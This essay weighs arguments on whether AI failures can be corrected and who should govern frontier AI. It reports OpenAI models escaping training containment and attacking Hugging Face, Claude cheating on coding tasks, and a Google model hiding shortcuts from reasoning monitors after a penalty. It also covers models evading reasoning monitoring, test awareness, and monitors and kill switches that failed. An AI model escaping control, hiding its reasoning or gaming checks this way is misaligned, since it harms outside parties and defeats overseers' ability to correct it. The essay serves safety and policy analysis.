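Some alignment researchers expect AI failures of growing size long before one that could kill everyone. They argue this by extending the story of Bob, the colleague on trial as mock dictator of a town. In practice, they say, Bob would start as an intern and rise through real jobs, perhaps to manager, then mayor, then provincial governor. To surprise everyone once he reached the top, he would have to hide his intentions perfectly in every earlier job while still making mistakes at everything else. The researchers allow that people might explain the failures away, but in that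 case humanity would have had many chances to correct the problem and failed to use them.

Defenders of the one-try argument reply that a system still too weak to take over might never consider trying, so monitors would find no plan. Developers could correct every failure they saw and still not know whether they had removed a dangerous tendency or only the forms that had appeared so far.

Yudkowsky and Soares use Newton's physics to argue that a theory with a good record can still fail in new conditions. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, aliens promise great wealth if humanity makes an interstellar delivery and threaten to destroy humanity if the delivery fails. Scientists who had just discovered Newton's laws would have made an enormous number of successful predictions, but they would still fail because the laws break down near the speed of light. Their only warnings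 would be small anomalies, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury, and a regulator would have to refuse permission based on those alone.

The story shows that a theory can pass every ordinary test and still fail outside the range those tests covered, but not that superintelligence lies outside the range of today's alignment methods. The moon landings were also new, and Newton's laws were accurate enough for them.

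Gradual progress helps only if a system's aims become visible along with its abilities, and tests are becoming a less reliable way to reveal those aims. *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi's review of the safety documents for Google's model of that name, reports that the model is much more aware of being tested than earlier models. The review found mixed evidence on how much this awareness affects the results.

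### Aligning one generation at a time

People may never have to align a superintelligence themselves. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an essay written in reply to the book, proposes that people align an AI about as capable as they are. That AI would align a slightly more capable successor, which would align the next, so no system in the chain would have to align one vastly smarter than itself.

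The more ambitious version of the plan starts with AIs that people could trust with any amount of power. Developers might run the equivalent of 10,000 excellent researchers at ten times human speed. In a year they would do 100,000 researcher-years of work, although research in which each step depends on the one before would advance by only ten years.

A more modest version requires only that the starting AI follow instructions reliably on research tasks that would take a human expert 12 months. People then ask it to build a system they can trust with 24-month tasks, and that system builds one for harder tasks and other fields. The essay suggests two ways for the weaker AI to check the stronger one. Many copies of the weaker AI could share the grading, or it could test the stronger AI on problems whose answers it has withheld, such as forecasting questions about past events.

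The essay describes this as a basin, in which partly aligned systems would help build better-aligned ones. Whether that happens depends on whether errors shrink or grow from one generation to the next. In a toy model where each generation inherits 80% of the previous one's misalignment, about 11% of the original amount is left after ten generations. If misalignment instead grows by 20% with each generation, it is more than six times as large after ten.

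Yudkowsky and Soares don't think the chain can start. In a passage of their book that the essay quotes, they argue that solving alignment would take an AI smarter than humanity's geniuses, and that nobody could trust such an AI before alignment was solved. They say a merely human-level AI, if honest, would admit that it couldn't solve the problem. The essay argues that the chain can start with AIs that can be trusted with year-long research tasks much like the ones they trained on, and that these AIs don't need to be geniuses.

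Commenters on the essay thought this assumed most of what it had to prove. One pointed out that Anthropic's Claude still cheated on hour-long programming tasks, where a machine can check for cheating. It is much harder to judge whether a proposed change makes an AI more trustworthy, and an AI that learns from human judgements learns to satisfy the judges. In an early experiment, a simulated hand learned to look as if it was holding a ball, because this was easier than holding it and the judges couldn't tell the difference. Alignment research could likewise convince people and still be wrong.

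The plan also creates a new way to fail. A misaligned model that helps design its successor can pass on its own aims and leave any takeover to a more capable system. In that case people would face a critical try when they handed over the research, perhaps long before any AI could defeat them directly.

It is also unclear whether the steps are small. If each generation of models can complete tasks twice as long as the last could, every step is one doubling, but the increase in hours keeps growing. Researchers disagree about which measure better predicts how hard it will be for one model to supervise the next. The successor plan may well make alignment easier if it starts from a trustworthy AI, but people would still have to establish that the starting AI was trustworthy.

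### Two readings of "first try"

Some critics think the one-try argument depends on an ambiguity. The claim that people get only one try at AI could mean that the first general AI they build will kill everyone if it is misaligned. That would be alarming if true, but it looks false, because today's systems are already fairly general and have plenty of faults, and people have survived them.

The phrase could also mean that people won't be able to reverse the spread of AI once it is widely used. This is probably true, but it is equally true of electricity and the internet, and neither had to be perfect from the start. If "first try" refers to the system that finally disempowers people, these critics add, "last try" would be clearer, since many other tries will have come before it.

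Yudkowsky's defenders can accept the new name, because his claim concerns the first system able to take over, which need not be the first general one. Practice on weaker systems doesn't make a failure at that point reversible. The comparison with electricity is also too reassuring, because AI agents throughout the economy, unlike electricity, might resist people who try to change them. Carlsmith's correlation cases describe how people could lose control that way.

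The critics are right that if the first AGI is about as capable as a person, people can probably withdraw it and try again, provided they haven't already let vast numbers of copies run things they depend on. But this doesn't show that they could do the same with the far more capable systems that came later.

### The developers' case for iterative deployment

Iterative deployment means releasing gradually more capable systems and correcting the faults found at each step. In its July 2026 account of a model trained for long-running tasks, OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, because test conditions never perfectly match real use. It concludes that a company should start with limited access, watch the model closely and keep the ability to pause or withdraw it. The company can then turn each failure it sees into a new test before giving more people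 access.

The method worked in that case, and OpenAI saw no serious evasion of its new safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access. But the company published this account in the same month it disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, a failure that affected outsiders.

Iterative deployment works under the same conditions as ordinary software repair, and OpenAI recognises in its rules that some harms don't meet them. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives five criteria for choosing which dangers to prepare for, including that the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable". According to the July account, failures missed by tests may also have greater consequences as models take on longer tasks.

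OpenAI said in September that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation because each new level of capability brings new complexity, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. That is a reason to expect some lessons from earlier systems not to carry over. Staged release works well for finding faults that show up while the stakes are low, but it offers much less protection against a system that behaves well at every stage until it no longer has to.

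### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused work twice in 2026. The pauses are probably the best evidence so far of how a developer learns from a failure it has survived.

Immediately after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research systems from running wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then let workloads resume one at a time as each met new security requirements. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release for two weeks. On 18 August its largest planned training run was still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Previously, its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. The expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covers.

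OpenAI later ran the new monitoring on the record of the July attack. It raised an alert about 30 minutes after the models left their test environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This test probably overstates how well the monitoring works, because the designers already knew about the attack and models in a recording can't react to being watched.

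A fairer test came in September, when another model reached the live internet during training. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the run, which was expected to stop automatically, didn't, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, and the eleven-day pause followed.

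OpenAI has since built a central control that can end a job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, whether or not the job responds. In November OpenAI reported that it now trains frontier models with no live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the containment so it can find the gaps first. And it held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

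This record gives considerable support to the optimists' view. The September failure did less harm than the July one, and monitoring that OpenAI had expanded after July caught a case nobody had planned for. A company in a commercial race also stopped work even though doing so significantly hurt its own interests.

Still, OpenAI repaired the weaknesses in containment and monitoring that the July failure exposed, and then the September failure exposed another in the automatic stop. Most of the repairs limit what a misbehaving model can do rather than making it less likely to misbehave. OpenAI says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research. The 35-second control helps only once someone has decided to stop a job, and it can't stop a copy running on somebody else's computers. In September, people had two and a half hours to sort out their confusion, and they might not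 have that long with a more dangerous system.

### Google's accidental penalty

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors read it for signs of trouble. Training can unintentionally make this reasoning less reliable as evidence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that in one of Google's training runs, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

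Google noticed the mistake, measured its effect and published the result, and no one was harmed. People who believe AI failures can be corrected expect them to be handled this way. Google cites the episode to explain why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI's September guidelines contain a similar rule, that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning.

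The episode is also close to what Christiano and others had warned about, since punishing a model for visible misbehaviour made more of the misbehaviour invisible. The written reasoning alone would have shown a 61% improvement. Google knew this was misleading because it could also count the shortcuts that the model didn't mention. Developers may be unable to count these for a more capable model whose work they can't check.

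Leaving the reasoning alone doesn't guarantee that it is honest, either. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have found that it does not always reflect a model's real motivations or goals, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune that the company had designed its training to minimise the chance of models learning to lie in their reasoning. thezvi notes that Argon can often get past monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, but that doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. For now, this weaker performance gives the monitors an advantage, which could shrink as models improve.

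### How fast abilities can change between checks

Correction also depends on checking often enough. The UK AI Security Institute measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat a small, weakly defended one. On 1 December the institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that both OpenAI models had compromised its hardest network without help in every run they completed. That network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in, and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never compromised it.

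The institute ran these tests with the models' safeguards off and no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A company that was defending itself would be a harder target, and taking over the world would be far harder than breaking into one network. But a regulator still relying on the April result in December would have been badly out of date. Test results become outdated sooner if progress is speeding up, as the evaluator METR estimates it is at Anthropic.

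Results can jump like this even if the underlying skill improves smoothly. Suppose a break-in takes 20 steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will succeed about 1% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds 12% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. So Kraus could be right that AI's abilities will rise without a sharp break, and Yudkowsky and Soares could also be right that what an AI can get away with will change abruptly. Testers have some chance of seeing the change coming if they measure the separate steps, but they may see nothing until it has happened if they record only complete successes.

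### Whether warning shots would teach the right lesson

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they think AI developers can't do what NASA's engineers did after a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967. The engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky coolant line. The pure oxygen in the cabin had made the fire worse. Six of the seven later Apollo missions sent to land on the moon succeeded. When an AI model misbehaves, Yudkowsky and Soares argue, its developer retrains it until the behaviour is rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it.

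OpenAI's response to the failures of 2026 only partly fits this description. The company found where its containment and stopping procedures had failed and repaired them, much as NASA would have. To address the models' behaviour, it improved the rewards used in training and applied its main alignment techniques at more stages, as it explained in August. These changes may help, but they don't trace the cause of the behaviour.

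People may also learn the wrong lesson from a disaster. An AI that causes a survivable disaster is probably too weak to take over, so what happened may reveal little about superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might reply that the danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must quickly build a better defence. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies might say that the model needed to be smarter.

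Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that a shock produces sensible policy. Before COVID, some biosecurity experts warned about laboratory leaks and research that makes viruses more dangerous. Researchers still dispute whether a leak caused the pandemic, but the possibility alone could have justified banning the riskiest work. That work was still going on in August 2025, largely unrestricted around the world.

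Kraus thinks it would take a separate book to assess Yudkowsky and Soares's general claim that humanity isn't great at responding to shocks. He expects job losses, scams and other disruptions to alarm the public well before superintelligence arrives, which he thinks could lead governments to act. The events of 2026 support him to some extent. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares described the response to AI's warning signs as more or less a collective shrug. A year later OpenAI had paused training twice, and six companies had signed the White House Accord. According to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*, the companies signed after OpenAI's models had escaped their tests and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned about people losing control of AI. The reaction was therefore about loss of control as well as hacking. However, the Accord can't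 be enforced.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence, but only if people in government had already prepared for one. They compare this to the American response to the attacks of September 11. The United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse.

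## The case for leaving alignment to professionals

If people respond to a disaster with whatever plan somebody has already prepared, it matters who prepared it. Those who would leave alignment to professionals want the plan to come from people who can tell a working safeguard from one that only looks reassuring. Most of them still think the public has a stake in the result. In his July 2026 essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed that a body of experts test the most powerful models and judge whether they are safe enough to release. He also wrote that technologists alone should not decide what values people live by after AGI arrives.

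### Rare knowledge, and rules that go out of date

Judging a safety result often requires knowing what the training rewarded and what the test could not detect, as Google's misleading 61% fall in openly discussed shortcuts showed. Few people have this inside knowledge, and many of them work for AI companies.

Hassabis wants industry to pay for most of the testing because attracting the best technical staff and giving them enough computing power will be expensive. People in the industry complain that CAISI, the federal testing centre, lacks the expertise and funds to examine frontier models properly, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the centre has also had trouble keeping a director. Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) reports that the Trump administration replaced its original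 choice because he had once worked for Anthropic, and that Chris Fall then resigned after about three months in the job. Turning away people who have worked for AI companies rules out much of the available expertise.

Experts disagree, and Hassabis admits that nobody knows for sure what will happen. The argument from knowledge is that professionals may judge badly, but people who can't interpret the tests would have even less basis for judgment.

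Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that AI is advancing faster than lawmakers can respond. He compares the problem to the hobbits' attempt in *The Lord of the Rings* to rouse Treebeard, a slow, wise tree whose kind take a day to say hello, while an army cuts down his forest. In four years, he writes, AI models have gone from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Congress can take several years to act, so a safety test written into law might be outdated before the law took effect. An expert body could replace the test within months, and Hassabis suggests doing so every quarter at first.

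Acting early has its own risks. In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected AI to become dangerous but couldn't tell how. It thought detailed rules might well miss the worst risks, so it supported transparency laws instead. By June 2026 Amodei believed that binding rules were due, and he worried that governments' first steps were at least a year behind the technology. He connects this with the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people, experts as well as legislators, often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily.

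The experts have not been especially quick either. Three states have already passed frontier AI laws. Hassabis hoped to have his standards body working before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, but in October its successor was still only a plan. The states could move fast partly because their laws leave most of the technical content to the companies' own safety frameworks. This supports letting experts write the details, but not waiting for them to organise themselves.

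### Findings that are dangerous to publish

Some safety research produces instructions for doing harm. A team that tests whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon may find out how to build one. *Democratising AI* (2023) gives the example of an AI tool that someone could easily repurpose to discover toxins for chemical weapons. It concludes that giving everyone access to such a tool may not be desirable, although developers can sometimes widen access in stages.

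The tests also need some secrecy, because a developer that knows the questions in advance can train a model to answer them well without making it safer. Hassabis therefore wants his standards body eventually to write tests that companies do not see beforehand.

This is a good reason to limit who reads the dangerous details, but a weaker reason to limit who decides. Congressional committees already hear intelligence evidence in closed session, and a tester can publish a verdict on a model without explaining how to attack it. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to catch the professionals' mistakes.

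### Soares on whoever is in a position to act

Nate Soares defended action by a small group in much more dire circumstances. Some years before he and Yudkowsky published their book, he responded to the objection that a small part of humanity should not get so much control over the future. He wrote that a competent worldwide collaboration would ideally manage the arrival of AGI, but since none exists, preventing a catastrophe falls to whoever is able to do it at the time. He also doubted that a committee would design anything well, given how committee-run institutions perform today.

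Soares wanted this group to end the immediate danger that someone might destroy the world with AGI and then, instead of ruling, hand the larger questions to a process that left room for moral progress. He thought it would be a tragedy for any one society to make its present values permanent, and asked readers to imagine that the Romans had done so 2,000 years ago. For much the same reason, he rejected an immediate, binding vote by all of humanity on every aspect of the future.

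He gave three reasons for trusting the group to hand over power. Anyone who solved alignment would have shown unusual competence and good sense. Most people would, on reflection, rather leave room for moral growth than impose their current opinions. And the serious alignment researchers he knew of were already trying to avoid shaping the future in their own image.

These reasons are the weakest part of the argument. Solving a technical problem doesn't show that someone will give up power afterwards, and in 2026 the people best placed to act are executives of competing companies, not the researchers Soares had in mind. He thought by far the most likely outcome was that people would fail at alignment and destroy themselves, and his organisation, MIRI, now wants governments to halt the work. His argument applies to an emergency in which nobody else can act, and gives much less support to a small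 group that decides while legislatures and courts still function.

Committees are also hard to avoid. Hassabis would put a board in charge of his standards body, and it would include rival companies' representatives.

### What an alarmed public might ask for

Another worry is that public pressure will direct effort towards harms that are easy to see. Amodei regards hostility to data centres as largely an outlet for wider economic anxieties about AI. Voters can see how a data centre affects their electricity bills, but not whether a model running inside it is hiding its aims. Politicians who respond to these voters may devote scarce time and expertise to power prices and neglect alignment.

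A *Wall Street Journal* poll gives this some support. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports that 63% of Americans in the poll favoured pausing both AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place. Stopping construction might buy time, but it would not make any model better aligned. But Austin also cites a poll in which 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI down, which is close to what Hassabis and Amodei want.

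Misinformed pressure can also come from national leaders. Trump has dismissed warnings about AI's risks as "hoaxes", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Protecting technical judgements from politics therefore means protecting them from presidents too, which is harder than excluding the public from the decisions.

### Himmelreich's objections to "democratizing AI"

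In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) makes the fullest philosophical case against wide participation. He opposes the demand that more people be more involved in more decisions about AI, from its design to its use.

Participation takes money and time and may lead to worse-informed decisions, so its supporters need to justify it. They usually appeal to legitimacy, the idea that people are entitled to a say in whatever has power over them. *Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024), which disagrees with Himmelreich, reports that he accepts legitimacy could justify participation where something coerces people, has pervasive effects on their lives or draws them into a system of cooperation. He thinks AI does none of these things by itself. If a court uses software to help it decide who stays in jail, for example, the coercion comes from the court, which could already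 jail people without the software.

Himmelreich has four further objections to wider participation. It would duplicate existing governance, and it would use resources in a way that leads to injustice. It would also have moral blind spots of its own, because the public overlooks things. Finally, it is the wrong kind of remedy for the injustices that make people ask for it.

The objection that participation takes too much time depends heavily on the form of participation. If a million people each spent one working day on a release decision, they would use about 4,000 years of full-time work. A panel of 100 people meeting for ten days would use about four. Maas and Moreno Inglés accept that involving everyone is impractical and argue for representative groups instead.

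They also reply that AI does coerce people, in the sense that nobody in a modern society can opt out of it. Hospitals, banks and courts all use it. I find the claim about opting out more convincing than the word "coerce", but alignment failures are a better example than any that either side uses.

Hugging Face had not chosen to use the OpenAI models that attacked it. Those models affected people directly, not through a court or bank, so Himmelreich's point that the power belongs to an older institution doesn't apply to them, and it would apply even less to a system that took control from everyone. His paper appeared in January 2022, before ChatGPT, when most of the debate was about software that helped institutions make decisions.

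Other philosophers share his concern. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025) warns that wide participation could be cumbersome and demand a lot of citizens, and recommends indirect democratic oversight. But it adds that AI might make public deliberation easier, which would weaken the objection over time. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) go further in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, rejecting eight common arguments against democratizing AI as misconceptions.

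Himmelreich wants to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic, and does not conclude that companies should decide. His view supports an expert agency under elected officials much better than it supports an industry body that answers to its own members.

### Three designs for expert-led governance

By July 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. All three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release and differed mainly over who should make the final decision, according to Axios.

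#### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis proposes that the United States set up a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates brokerage firms and is funded by them. Most of the board's members would be independent. Hassabis told Axios that he imagines winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, sitting with other experts and with representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. He mentions no seats for the general public.

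The process would have four steps:

1. The body sets benchmark scores above which a model counts as "frontier-class", and updates them as AI improves. The rules cover every model above the line, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its weights are public.
2. The developer shares the model with the body up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests it for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and other fields, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories help where national security is involved.
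4. After release, the developer works with the body to fix any critical weakness that comes to light.

Developers would share their models voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved effective and robust, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the American market. Hassabis says this requirement could follow quickly, but he doesn't say who would judge the tests or set a deadline. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, understood the practical case for starting with a voluntary scheme but called for a clear roadmap to a mandatory one.

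The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the frontier developers if the situation became serious enough. This may be the most important power in the plan, but Hassabis gives it half a sentence and doesn't explain what would trigger a slowdown or what would happen to a company that refused to join. The 30-day review also has a gap, because it comes after training and internal use, where the worst failures of 2026 began.

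Critics also fear that costly rules would entrench the largest companies, which already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated process. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.2% of revenue from a company earning $10 billion and 20% from one earning $100 million. To address this, Hassabis proposes exempting every model below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities. The exemption protects a small company until it builds a model good enough to compete with the leaders, when it would face the full cost.

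#### Amodei's federal agency

Amodei bases his June proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. Any AI model above a set threshold of computing power would have to be independently tested for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the results were bad enough, the government could block or reverse the model's release. A federal agency could do the testing itself or authorise and inspect private testers.

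Under Anthropic's plan, the power to block a deployment would exist from the first day. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan, published eight days earlier, could not stop a deployment.

An official with a veto could use it to punish a company for its politics. Amodei would confine the veto to the four risks and add protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic had no such protections in June, when the administration froze its most powerful models overnight with an export-control order. The company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure to follow.

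David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the US state motor vehicle offices known for long queues. He argued that models would wait for approval while China, which would not adopt the same constraints, moved ahead. Fortune (2026) replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. Amodei shares the concern about China and opposes a full pause because of it, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He would slow development, keep the export controls and seek agreement with China on safety.

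That essay, published on 30 November, also proposes earlier checks. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, developers would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, and might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. This would close much of the gap left by a review just before release. Amodei said that Anthropic had already delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals have been poorly received outside the company. Some critics think they are too weak. Representative Greg Casar, for instance, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

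#### Altman's international forum

Sam Altman proposed in the *Financial Times* an American-led forum that would certify countries, companies and safety standards. It would use access to frontier models and markets to persuade countries and companies to comply. The forum would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

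National rules aren't enough, since a badly aligned system could harm people far from the country that built it. But the threat of exclusion works only on those who need American models or customers. Kahn notes that a government could develop a powerful model for its own military, never sell it in the United States and ignore the standards. He also describes Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as almost equal to the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. A country with such a model loses less by staying out.

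International rules have some support. On 22 September, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI. The next day, Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, and he asked for national and international standards, as Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

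Hassabis's design has come the closest of the three to being put into practice. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight.

The companies tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. The founders were still considering whether it should test models itself. They had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, to run it.

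They originally wanted federal oversight. In July Bloomberg reported that the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop a proposal for an AI body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which also oversees FINRA. The plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

A brokerage that deals with the public generally has to belong to FINRA, and a federal regulator, the SEC, backs FINRA's decisions. Austin argues that self-regulation works in finance only because of the SEC, and that the AI companies' new authority has no equivalent and probably won't get one. Even with the SEC above it, critics have accused FINRA of going easy on the firms that fund it. The AI companies have not said what enforcement powers their authority would have. If it has none, a developer could ignore any verdict it dislikes.

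A private body would also struggle to coordinate a slowdown, which would be its most important power in an emergency and the hardest to use. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, and the companies have called this the biggest obstacle to working together on safety. Trump has threatened to use criminal and regulatory powers against the companies if they try to slow AI development.

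Companies outside the group also object. The chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian developer, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to his largest competitors writing them. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination altogether and thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products, ETV Bharat reports.

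The founders can reply that they asked for a government regulator and didn't get one. In September, OpenAI's head of global affairs was still urging Washington to create formal standards and a regulatory body. In the meantime, a voluntary authority could develop tests that a later government might make compulsory. That is a reasonable defence of starting without the government, provided some government eventually adopts the tests. According to Austin, the companies were still building the authority in mid-October.

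### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump secured a looser arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

According to the terms quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, the signatories promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during both training and deployment, and to make sure the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. The promised internal team and outside auditor are to check whether these controls work as intended. Monitoring during training covers the early stages that Hassabis's 30-day review would miss.

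However, an auditor can find that a control works as intended even if the company designed it to do too little. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no single testing method and provides no common auditor. The signatories also declared that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, which is closer to Zuckerberg's view than to Hassabis's. Under this arrangement, executives and boards still make the final decisions, even if they lack the technical knowledge on which the case for professionals rests.

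The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Austin reads this as something like an informal waiver of antitrust law, but an unreliable one. The morning after the signing, the Federal Trade Commission revealed that it had been investigating several of the signatories for weeks. The administration could permit the coordination it liked and threaten to prosecute companies for the rest.

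Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", and Sacks said they were accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The signatories left open the possibility of its terms becoming law. Anthropic has since begun working with evaluators embedded in the company. CNA reported that the deadlines for hiring an auditor and setting minimum internal standards come from the companies' meeting on 3 December. Neither deadline has passed yet.

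## The case for involving the public

Neither the White House accord nor the planned Standards Authority gives the people who could die in an AI catastrophe a say in whether anyone risks one. Three separate arguments support giving them a say. People might have a right to consent to the risks, even if experts judge every risk correctly. Even if people have no such right, governments might need public pressure before they would restrain the companies. Outsiders might also improve alignment work.

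### Consent to the risk

The 2023 essay *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* argues that ordinary people could reasonably see the building of AGI as a hostile act. It starts from the principle that risking a stranger's life wrongs the stranger, while risking your own may only be foolish. Promising to share the benefits doesn't remove the wrong. Someone who grabs a short-sighted man in an alley, drugs him and corrects his eyesight with a laser has taken away his right to choose, even if the operation goes perfectly.

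Some people who have worked at AI companies describe the bet on AI in similar terms. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, thinks the risk from present models is low but puts the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused the companies of "gambling with our lives".

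Altman said in an October interview that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and for people having agency. Austin objects that nobody elected him to make that choice. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, makes the same complaint about the whole industry. Altman's appeal to agency is reasonable for people who choose to use a risky product, but it doesn't cover people who never use it and could be harmed anyway.

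The essay allows that a small enough risk and a large enough benefit might justify the bet. But even an AGI that did exactly what its makers wanted could be unwelcome, because it would spread their values to everybody else. In the essay's thought experiment, the maker is waiting to press a button that will transform the world. All eight billion people file past first, and each learns what the button does and may shoot the maker to prevent it. The essay predicts that the maker would be dead before the hundredth person arrived.

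That is probably right, but the abolition of slavery would have failed the same test. If even one person in a thousand objected to a change, that would be eight million people. Giving everyone a veto over whatever affects them would therefore block almost everything, including most attempts to make AI safer.

The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what ought to be done, but denies that this gives them authority. In *Democratic Authority* (2008) he calls the mistake of thinking it does the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor, for example, may know which diet would add ten years to a stranger's life and still have no right to impose it. On Estlund's view, a supporter of expert control would make the same mistake by arguing that experts should decide because they know best.

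Estlund's point doesn't show that the public should decide either, because a majority also needs a justification for its authority. He justifies democracy on the grounds that people with a wide range of reasonable views could accept it and that it tends to decide better than chance. Competence therefore still matters, because public votes on AI risk would lack the second part of this justification if they did no better than a coin toss.

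The usual reply to the consent argument is that most technologies put people at risk without their consent. Drivers endanger pedestrians, and smoke from a power station reaches people who don't use its electricity. One commenter on *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* pointed out that the basic argument would also have applied to industrialisation, and worried that acting on it then might have done more harm than good. The essay's writer answered that earlier machines still needed people to run them, and that leaders are limited in what they can do because soldiers can mutiny and workers can leave. The owner of an army of obedient AGIs would not face that limit.

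Pedestrians don't consent to each passing car, but they have a say in the rules of the road. Legislatures set speed limits, courts award compensation, and voters can replace the legislators. Compensation and later elections would be no use if AI caused human extinction, so people can only have a say before the risk is taken.

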